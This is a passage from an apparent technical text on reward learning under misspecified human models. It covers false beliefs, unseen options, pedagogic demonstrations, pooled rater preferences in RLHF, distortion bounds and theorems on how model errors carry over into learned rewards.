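Someone who demonstrates a task may see everything and still misunderstand how the environment works. Suppose that the mug carrier doesn't mind the carpet but wrongly believes that furniture blocks the direct way across the living room, making that route four steps long instead of two. She expects a return of 7.3 from the living room and 8.1 from the hall, so with β = 1 she takes the hall 69 per cent of the time. A learner that uses the real layout, and assumes that she does too, can fit her choices only by giving the carpet a reward of about −1.7. A robot with that reward function will take the longer route through the hall to protect the carpet, even though nobody is worried about it.

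Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such a person as acting well given how she believes the world works. They keep the maximum-causal-entropy model but calculate the soft value of an action using the probabilities she assigns to its outcomes, which may differ from the true ones.

The learner now has to infer both the person's beliefs and her rewards, and different combinations of the two can explain the same actions. Reddy and colleagues therefore estimate her beliefs first, from tasks where the learner already knows her goal, and then use those beliefs to infer her rewards in new tasks. The known tasks need to have different targets, because if she always headed for the same one, a belief that every action leads straight to it would explain everything she did.

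One study tested reward learning on a simulated user who moved around a grid of 49 squares with mixed-up buttons. She might press "left" and go down, and she never corrected her idea of what "left" does. Standard inverse reinforcement learning could not learn her rewards from these demonstrations. The same algorithm learned accurate rewards when it was given her beliefs about the buttons, estimated beforehand from tasks with known rewards. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

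Reddy and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player made five attempts at each of nine landing sites. Their actions made more sense if the game's physics were slower than they really were, as if the players underestimated gravity. A program then used these estimated beliefs about the physics to work out where each player was trying to go, and fired the thrusters that would take the craft there. This help significantly increased successful landings and reduced crashes.

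The players' own ratings support the idea that they misunderstood the controls, not the goal. Without help, they gave an average of 6.4 out of 7 to "I understood how to complete the task" and 2.8 to "My intended actions were carried out". But they may have known how fast the craft fell and reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may plan with a simplified picture even when they know the real one. With the players, the study tested only whether the estimated beliefs help a program assist people. It did not infer the players' rewards from their flying, so the evidence for better reward learning comes entirely from the simulated user.

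### Ignorance and temptation

In everyday life, a learner rarely has a set of tasks with known goals. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, instead give every combination of wants, beliefs and biases a prior probability and calculate which combinations best explain what the person did. The beliefs in their examples are about which restaurants are open. The main bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, and k is higher for more impatient people. Someone who discounts this way may plan to take $110 on day 31 rather than $100 on day 30, but take the $100 when day 30 comes.

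In one example, a woman walking towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route comes to a doughnut shop and goes in. A simple preference for doughnuts doesn't explain this, because another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. She may have wanted the café and given in to temptation on the way, she may not have known about the closer branch, or she may like the second branch better. In another example, someone takes a long route past a noodle shop, which is closed, and eats at the café. Noodles may have been her first choice if she didn't know the shop was closed, but a learner that assumes she knew can't infer this.

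Evans and colleagues compared their algorithm's explanations with those of people who looked at the same routes. When 71 people wrote explanations without being told what the walker knew, their three most common kinds of explanation were the three the algorithm ranked highest. False beliefs and plain preferences both ranked above temptation.

In another test, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. Of the 50, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, and the algorithm gave this a probability of 59 per cent. The margin of error on the 54 per cent is seven points, so we can't tell whether most people would agree. But the participants clearly weren't just counting choices, since that would have favoured doughnuts.

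These tests show that the algorithm's inferences are somewhat like those people make about each other, but not whether either set of inferences is correct, because the walkers were drawings with no preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

### Options the person never considered

Someone who thinks a shop is closed, or has never noticed it, behaves as if it weren't there. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper buying peanuts in a supermarket that sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking one that contains more peanuts. She notices only the expensive packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

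The list matters because the Boltzmann rule divides by a sum over every option the person could have chosen. If she had only one option, its probability is 1 whatever she wants, and the learner can infer nothing from the choice. Suppose the robot considers two possibilities, that she values the flashy packet 2 more than the dull one or 2 less. With β = 1 and both packets on the robot's list, each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds in favour of "more" by about 7.4. If the odds start even, they are 55 to 1 after two purchases, though she hasn't chosen between the packets.

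If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list of her options, the robot can easily tell that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues sort the other mistakes in the list by how it differs from the person's real options, and by whether the best option across the two was actually open to her. They simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids containing lava, with 24 cases for each class of mistake. The last column gives the average loss, which is how much less return the robot got than one with the correct list.

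| Class | The robot's list | Could the person choose the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | 0.00 |
| B2 | Adds options she didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every class, so the mistake usually didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. Swapping the two lists turns A1 into A2. If the person would choose the same thing from either list, any harm in one direction is an equal benefit in the other so, as Freedman and colleagues prove, the expected loss is zero when both directions are equally likely. The proof doesn't cover a robot that always makes the same mistake. Leaving out real options also tended to make the robot too confident in what it had learned, while adding options tended to make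 it less confident than it should have been.

The average for B3 is large because of a few very bad cases, the worst at 24.7. With 24 cases and so much variation, the figure of 2.06 is very uncertain, but the cause of the very bad ones is clear. In one example, the person can demonstrate only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list leaves out the other bad route and includes shorter routes with less lava. Her choice is the worst on that list for someone who dislikes lava and long walks, so the robot infers that she likes both.

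Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options when in doubt. If the list includes everything the person could have done, and she had at least two unequal options, her choice can't be the worst one on it. The advice doesn't help with the peanut shopper. She had noticed only one packet, so the robot's list was already too long, and the packet she bought was the worst item on it.

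Longer lists can also do harm when the person did have a real choice. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at a square marked as the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the place to stop. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot wrongly assumed the person had rejected this route, which led to a loss of 0.67. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and most of their options were drawn at random, so the results don't show which mistakes are common in real life.

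### Demonstrations meant as lessons

A person who knows a robot is learning from her may choose her actions to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call someone *literal* if she just does the task and *pedagogic* if she picks the demonstration that best signals what she wants. The robot's learning algorithm can assume either kind of person, and that assumption may be wrong.

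In their example, the robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and must learn whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is fine, a literal person takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the probability that grass is off limits at two-thirds, whereas if it assumes she is pedagogic, it is certain. A robot that wrongly assumes a literal person is pedagogic therefore becomes certain that grass is off limits, though she never meant to tell it so. A robot that wrongly assumes a pedagogic person is literal is only less sure than it could have been.

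Milli and Dragan prove that the first mismatch never does better than the second, in any task where the person and the robot want the same result. Write U(person, robot) for how well a pair does, with the robot labelled by the kind of person it expects. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot responds optimally to the person it expects. The middle one holds if someone who tries to teach a literal robot does at least as well as someone who doesn't try.

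A test of whether this holds for real people used demonstrations by 60 participants from an earlier experiment on Mechanical Turk. Participants moved across a grid of tiles in three colours to a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per tile. In the literal condition, participants earned money only for their own points. In the pedagogic condition, they also earned money for the points of another person who would learn from their demonstration, and they more often visited several safe colours or looped on safe tiles. The robot then had to guess which of the eight possible reward functions was true.

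As the theorem predicts, a robot that expected teaching but observed literal people guessed right significantly less often than one that expected plain action but observed pedagogic people. More surprisingly, when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected plain action did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, though the difference was not significant. The model of teaching came from cognitive science, and its parameters had been chosen to match these demonstrations.

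Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people differ in how much they teach, and that this variation hurts a robot's performance more if the robot expects to be taught. They found some evidence for this. Performance did not change when they let the robot estimate how much each person was teaching. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions more accurately can make the robot worse at inferring what they want.

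## Many raters treated as one person

Developers of language models collect comparisons from many people, who may want different things. They usually pool the comparisons and fit a single reward function to them with the Bradley-Terry formula. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), this practice assumes that the utilities recovered from different raters are interchangeable, so that one label per pair is enough. A learner that assumes this can't distinguish a population in which 60% prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B from one hesitant person who picks A six times in ten.

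Suppose 60 per cent of people gain 1 if a chatbot gives answer A rather than answer B, 40 per cent lose 10, and nobody makes errors when comparing the two. A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so with β = 1 the fitted reward for A is higher than the reward for B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot trained on this reward function will tend to give A, but A leaves people worse off by an average of 3.4 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4).

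The frequencies here show only how large the two groups are, not how strongly anyone feels. If the majority gained 10 from A and the minority lost 1, the comparisons would be identical, and the average gain from A would be 5.6.

### What the pooled fit computes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's answers but that the learner doesn't see. It can be the rater's identity, her mood or the instructions she received. If u(a, z) is the utility of answer a in context z, the learner sees only

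p(a, b) = the share of contexts in which u(a, z) > u(b, z)

with ties counting as half. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by their Borda count, which is the average of p(a, b) over all answers b. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

The fit matches each answer's predicted number of wins to its actual number. The proof uses this property, which also settled the case of the rater who errs one time in five. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, so it must also have won more often.

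An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. Suppose there is a third answer, C. From best to worst, the majority ranks the answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

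B now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and everyone thinks C is worse than B. With the original numbers, ranking B first happens to be right, because B is better for the average person. If the majority instead gains 10 from A and the minority loses 1, ranking B first is wrong. Most people then prefer the answer with the higher average utility in every pair, but the fit still ranks B above A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

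They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always rank answers by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The two versions of the A and B example show why, since they produce the same data but have opposite correct rankings.

Borda count scores an answer by where each person ranks it, not by how much each person likes it, so it understates strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits the majority a little, but poorer students may lose a great deal. Average utility would give the poorer students' stronger preferences more weight, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could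 also be dangerous.

Raters can also gain by lying. In the example with three answers, the majority could claim to prefer C to B. B's average would fall to 40 per cent and C's would rise to 50, so the majority's favourite, A, would come first with 60.

The pooled fit still ranks answers by average utility (apart from some unusual distributions) if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer and independently across answers. This condition fails when an answer is especially divisive, as the grant information is.

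### Detecting a mixture in real data

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues learn a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. One version gives each answer a bell curve with its own mean and spread, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward values. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in reward that the answers explain, and attribute the rest to hidden context.

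They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful response, and for the other half the more harmless one. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. With the list version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore gave the lowest r² on the mixed data, even though they had no information about which question a rater had answered. But r² is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the bell-curve version's result for the mixed data, 0.53, was also the list version's result for the harmlessness data alone. The two halves of the dataset also differed in the instructions raters were given, so the test doesn't show how much the raters' own tastes differed.

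The learned spread can help make a reward model safer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. For the list version, the rate was 32 per cent when they used its average reward. It fell to 13 per cent when they instead used a value near the bottom of each answer's reward distribution, which penalises divisive answers. The list version's accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66 per cent, against 68 for the standard model.

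### How much average utility pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and makes Boltzmann errors, with the same β for everyone. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. If the distortion is 2, people may get, on average, only half the utility they could have had.

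As with a single rater, errors reveal something about how strongly people feel. If everyone in the 60–40 example made Boltzmann errors with β = 1, the majority would pick A 73 per cent of the time and the minority would almost never pick it. A would win 44 per cent of the comparisons, so the fit would correctly put B ahead, but it would estimate the gap at 0.25 instead of 3.4.

The remaining problem is the curve. If the chance of choosing an answer rose in a straight line with the gap in utility, an answer's average win rate would reveal its average utility. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so one person's strong preference changes the win rate less than several weak preferences that add up to the same utility. Gölz and colleagues measure this by dividing the slope of the curve at a gap of 0 by its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. The result is

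D = (β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

If a person picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1 per cent of the time, β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34.

No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many answers. Suppose, with β = 4.6, that 2.3 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every answer then wins half of its comparisons, so a method can only guess which one is special. With many answers, it will almost always pick an ordinary one, whose average utility is about 0.0098. The special answer's average is 0.023, or 2.34 times as much.

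If each person makes several comparisons, a method could in principle detect that the same few people always choose the special answer. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any method that gives little weight to an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. The methods in the table all do this.

| Method | Any answer allowed | Trained model must stay close to the original |
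|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Standard training on comparisons (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation | More than D, at most D² | Grows at least exponentially with β |

Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons. Its mix therefore does at least as well head to head as the mix with the highest average utility, so the distortion from the curve, a factor of D, enters only once. The proof for RLHF instead compares its answer with the highest-utility answer by how often each beats other answers. This brings in D twice, and D² is about 5.5 at β = 4.6.

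RLHF can do much worse when the trained model has to stay close to the original, as developers usually require. Suppose, again with β = 4.6, that 95 per cent of people value answer a at 0.22, b at 0 and c at 1. The other 5 per cent value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. If nearly every comparison includes c, then b wins 5.9 per cent of its comparisons with c and a wins 5.1 per cent, so b gets a higher reward than a. When people compare a and b directly, they choose a 70 per cent of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to change the fit. If the original model almost never gives answer c, the trained model can't give it often either and will mostly choose b, although the average utility of b is 0.05 and that of a is 0.21.

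If the choice of pairs is also correlated, so that some answers are compared with certain alternatives more often than other answers are, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, fits the same formula to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its top model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

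All these figures describe worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's actual ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person and to calculate the distortion for different groups. In the worst-affected group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. The loss from making a single choice for everyone was modest here, but a chatbot has far more than four possible answers.

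### How often raters disagree

The harm from pooling depends on how much raters disagree and whether taste or error causes the disagreement. Researchers can't determine either from many datasets. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that major public preference datasets have one rater per comparison or report only a consensus label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) gives the example of PRISM, in which each conversation has a single participant, so no two people rate the same item.

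In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets of human comparisons of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. Raters preferred different answers in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, MultiPref raters scored 0.27 and HelpSteer2 raters 0.39.

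Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in samples of the disputed pairs. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38 per cent of the disputes in MultiPref and 44 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. Factual errors and other faults in the answers contributed to 14 and 24 per cent respectively. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. However, they inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the raters, and their classifications agreed only moderately with one another.

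Reward models can hide these disputes. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the raters' combined scores. Where raters agreed on a preference, the model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points. Where raters strongly favoured opposite answers, the average difference was still 1.34, so an engineer could hardly tell from the model's scores alone whether the raters had agreed.

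Asking the same person twice separates taste from error more directly. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the rate at which two raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with herself, measures lasting differences between people. In the population split 60 to 40 with no errors, two random people disagree 48 per cent of the time and nobody disagrees with herself, so the difference is 48 points. If everyone instead picked A at random 60 per cent of the time, two people would still disagree 48 per cent of the time, but one person's two answers would differ just as often, so the difference would be zero.

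In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They again preferred a response they had first called "much better" 74 per cent of the time, and one they had first called "slightly better" 59 per cent of the time. The remaining cases weren't all reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". Some disagreement in preference data therefore probably comes from individuals changing their answers, even if Zhang and colleagues are right that mistakes are a minor cause. Ten people are too few to say how much.

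### Cycles and extra options

Pooled comparisons can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent, and no reward function can reproduce a cycle. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then a two-thirds majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward.

Most raters can prefer answer A to B, most can prefer B to C, and most can still prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such majority cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, if each person's ranking is random. Real rankings are far from random, because people agree that many answers are bad, so we can't infer from the theorem how common cycles are in practice.

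Most published tests of transitivity on chatbot answers use models as judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, GPT-4o's judgments violated transitivity in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3 per cent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* suggests that a model may use different rankings on different occasions, each consistent in itself, which would produce cycles when its answers are pooled. The same explanation also fits groups of people. These figures can't replace a test on human raters, who may be inconsistent more or less often and for other reasons.

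Evidence on irrelevant options is weaker still. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) trained policies on simulated preferences. With two options, the RLHF policy almost always chose the majority's favourite. Adding a third option made it switch to the other original option, much as adding C changed the ranking of A and B. A policy trained by the maximal-lottery method, on which Nash learning is based, kept choosing the majority's favourite.

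This reversal comes from pooling and doesn't show that any rater breaks Luce's axiom. Testing the axiom would require showing people menus of different sizes and seeing whether the odds between two answers change, which can't be done with datasets that contain only pairs.

### When a correct order is enough

People who defend pooled reward models can accept that the choice model is false. If a program only has to pick the best of several answers, the reward model has to rank them correctly but doesn't have to measure how much better one is than another. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) make this argument in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that each answer has one true utility and that raters are more often right when two answers differ more in utility, but they don't require this relationship to follow a logistic curve. They prove that a model that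 agrees closely enough with the raters' labels will also put most pairs in the right order.

The theorem requires a great deal of agreement. With one choice of settings, it guarantees the right order in about three-quarters of pairs only if the model matches 99.75 per cent of the labels and raters are right at least 97 per cent of the time on nearly all pairs. No model could match the labels that closely if raters disagreed as often as they do in MultiPref. The theorem therefore does little to justify reward models trained on real comparisons, though they may work well for other reasons.

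Sun and colleagues also compared Bradley-Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers in more than 12,000 runs. A classifier takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. To test each reward model, they had a language model write 500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. The classifiers generally selected better answers, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

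All the labels came from another reward model with added logistic errors, so the data fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Classifiers that didn't use the formula still often did better. This is good evidence that selecting answers doesn't require a model of the exact choice probabilities. But the experiment had only one source of preferences, so it couldn't test what happens when people want different things. When pairs are random, a classifier's reward is based on an answer's overall chance of winning, which is the Borda count again. Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with a classifier would therefore not help the 40 per cent who lose 10.

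Sun and colleagues show that the formula can hold for a group of raters who make no errors, if the differences between the raters follow the logistic curve usually assumed for one person's errors. In the 60–40 example, people's preferences instead fall into two clumps, at +1 and −10.

Ranking responses in the correct order is also less useful when training penalises the model for moving away from the original model, because the size of each reward gap then affects how often the trained model gives each response. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the original model gives A and B equally often, a reward gap of 0.41 makes the trained model give A about 58 times as often as B. Halving the gap keeps the same order but reduces that ratio to about 8.

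## How errors in the model of the person carry over into the learned reward

Suppose a person can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 4 in three steps, and her discount factor is 0.5. The later reward is worth 0.5³ × 4 = 0.5 to her today. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes the immediate reward about 62 per cent of the time. A learner given the immediate reward can infer the 0.5 from her choices, but it must then undo the discounting to recover the delayed reward. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.99, it infers a delayed reward of 0.5 / 0.99³, or about 0.52.

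The learner now has the two rewards in the wrong order. If both options were available, she would want the option with reward 4, but a robot using the learned rewards would bring her the one with reward 1.

A learner with a better guess about her discount infers the reward more accurately. One that assumes 0.6 infers a delayed reward of 2.31, and one that assumes 0.51 infers 3.77. If this held in general, a nearly correct model of human behaviour would give a nearly correct reward function. Whether it holds matters because no model of human behaviour will ever be perfect. Skalse and Abate, in a paper with the same title as Skalse's thesis, write that misspecification may be manageable if slight errors in the model cause only slight errors in the reward, but practically insurmountable if they can cause large ones. Two groups have studied the question mathematically, and only one reached a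 hopeful conclusion.

### A person designed to mislead the learner

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward function by one or more adjustable numbers, θ, and measure the learner's error as the squared distance between its θ and the true one. They measure the error in the model of the person as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and those the model predicts for the same θ.

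Their first theorem shows that a small error in the model of the person can still cause a large error in the learned reward. It covers any task with a continuous range of actions, any behavioural model and any set of recorded actions. However small a divergence from the model we allow, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. The squared error in the learner's estimate of that person's θ is more than half the largest possible.

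In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of a^θ · (1 − a)^(1 − θ), which is highest when a equals θ. The learner sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with a θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1 than the Boltzmann rule predicts, and otherwise follow the rule. Her choice then best fits a θ near 0, so the learner is wrong by almost the full range of θ. The interval can be so narrow that the learner's model still predicts choices almost perfectly overall.

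Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because her quirk affects exactly the recorded actions and no nearby ones.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

Their second theorem excludes quirks of this kind. It requires strong log-concavity, which means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Both the person and the model have to meet this condition. Then

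average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the second average covers the situations the person visits. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward error.

Roughly, the condition is that an action that loses its appeal as θ rises can't regain it as θ rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues also give a simple case where the condition fails. On a grid of nine squares, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

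The theorem guarantees little when c is small. If a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses between two actions whose values differ by θ, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the possible values of θ, where p is the probability of choosing the better action. The factor 2/c is about 19 if θ is at most 2, but about 44,000 if θ can be as large as 10.

Some ordinary people don't meet the condition. The carrier with wet hands drops one mug in a hundred however much she minds dropping them, so her chance of a drop doesn't depend on θ and the curve is flat. If her true penalty for a drop is 10, the divergence between her and the Boltzmann model is only 0.04, but the learner infers a penalty of 4.6.

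Hong and colleagues also work out how far particular biases can move a person away from the model. If the learner assumes a discount γ₁ and the person's is γ₂, the divergence is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

They prove a similar limit for someone who misjudges where her actions lead. Both limits shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are very loose estimates. For the person choosing between 1 now and 4 later, the formula gives a limit of 1,568, while the actual divergence when she makes the choice is about 1.2.

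### Tests with simulated biases and a copy of ten players

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the reward error stays in proportion to the divergence for more natural biases. On three small grids with lava, a simulated person could head for a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30 per cent of her moves went astray. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal, which it picked from 64 values between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues made the person either overestimate her control over her moves or use too low a discount factor, and increased the bias step by step. The error in the goal's value rose at most in proportion to the divergence.

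They found the same in the *Lunar Lander* game, where the learner had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed sideways, and others were still learning to fly.

To test the effect of real biases, Hong and colleagues had ten people play the game and trained a network to imitate all of them together. The players generally didn't allow enough for gravity, and when the pad was off to one side, they tended to crash before they had moved far enough across. The network's policy then stood in for the person whose reward was being learned. The researchers started with a near-optimal pilot as the learner's model of that person and replaced more and more of it with the network's policy. As they did so, the error in the learner's estimate of the pad's position fell, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the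 model caused a large one in the reward.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. By the end of the process, the learner's model is the same policy that produced the data, so the error has to disappear. A psychologist improving a model of human pilots has no such method for bringing it closer to the truth. The network also takes only the current situation as input, so it can't have the habits that Laidlaw and Dragan found in their Overcooked players, and it models ten people as one.

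### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function. Let f be the behavioural model the learner assumes and g the way the person in fact behaves. If her reward function is R₂, the learner sees g(R₂) and settles on some R₁ that explains it, so that

f(R₁) = g(R₂)

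The model tolerates the mistake if R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever this equation holds. Skalse and Abate use two meanings of "equivalent". In the weaker one, the two reward functions have the same optimal policies. In the stronger one, they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate also require that the person never does anything that is impossible under the model.

| Model the learner assumes | The optimal policies come out right if | The order of all policies comes out right if |
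|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Never |
| Boltzmann-rational | In every situation, the person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | The only mistake is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The only mistake is in the weight on unpredictability |

The optimality model has no tolerance because a single accidental trip across the carpet is enough to make both routes look equally good.

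The Boltzmann model does much better on the weaker standard. It still recovers the optimal policy from a person whose errors are unrelated to how much reward they lose, as long as she gets each decision right more often than not. Some carriers in the earlier examples don't meet this condition. The carrier who stands in the study thinking for nine seconds takes a useless action most often, and the one who wrongly believes that furniture blocks the living room usually takes the worse route.

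A wrong β only multiplies every reward by the same number, so it doesn't change the order. But the order can change if an engineer fixes part of the reward function in advance. For example, if the dishwasher's reward is set at 10 and the learner assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, it infers −1.45 for the carpet instead of −2. In the house with the longer hall, that error is enough to make the robot cross the carpet.

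Skalse and Abate also prove a general rule for which mistakes a model tolerates. If the model determines the reward up to equivalence when it is correct, it tolerates a mistake exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for a reward function equivalent to their own. The rule also applies to comparisons, where it explains Knox and colleagues' finding that mistaking the optimal advantage for the reward is harmless once the leftover constant is right. The optimal advantage and the reward then rank all policies in the same order.

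No standard model is robust to a wrong discount or a wrong belief about where actions lead, even by the weaker criterion. When Skalse and Abate published this result in 2023, they thought a nearly correct discount would presumably still give a similar ordering of policies. They couldn't check this because their definition classed reward functions only as equivalent or not, without measuring how much they differed.

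### A distance based on how rewards rank policies

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, needed a distance between reward functions to tell small errors from large ones. The obvious measure, subtracting one function from the other number by number, can be misleading. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 creates a large difference without changing any decision. Changing the reward for the hall from 0.001 to −0.001 creates a very small difference but leads to the opposite route.

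They use a distance called STARC, which the two of them had introduced with four co-authors the year before. To find the STARC distance between two reward functions,

1. take all the reward functions that differ from the first one only by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's chance outcomes, and pick the smallest (the one whose squared rewards add up to the least);
2. divide it by its length, so that its squares add up to 1;
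3. do the same with the second reward function;
4. take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they put all policies in the same order and 1 if they put them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that the distance is at most 0.5 is very weak.

Of the two raters from the section on comparisons, one values a mug in the dishwasher, on the counter and in the study at 10, 1 and 0, and the other at 10, 9 and 0. If each faces this choice repeatedly, potential shaping adds the same number to all three values, so the smallest version of each reward is the one whose values average zero. After scaling, the first rater's values are 0.81, −0.34 and −0.47, and the second's are 0.47, 0.34 and −0.81. The STARC distance between them is 0.42, which is large for two people who rank the outcomes identically. They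 are this far apart because policies can be random, and the raters disagree about many gambles.

The STARC distance also bounds the harm a wrong reward function can do. Suppose a robot switches to a policy that scores at least as high as its old one under the learned reward function, and measure the loss in true return as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. That loss is at most a fixed multiple of the STARC distance. The worst-case loss is also at least another fixed multiple of the distance, so a large distance always means that some such switch would greatly reduce the true return.

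With this distance, Skalse and Abate call a model ε-robust to a mistake if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies distance(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

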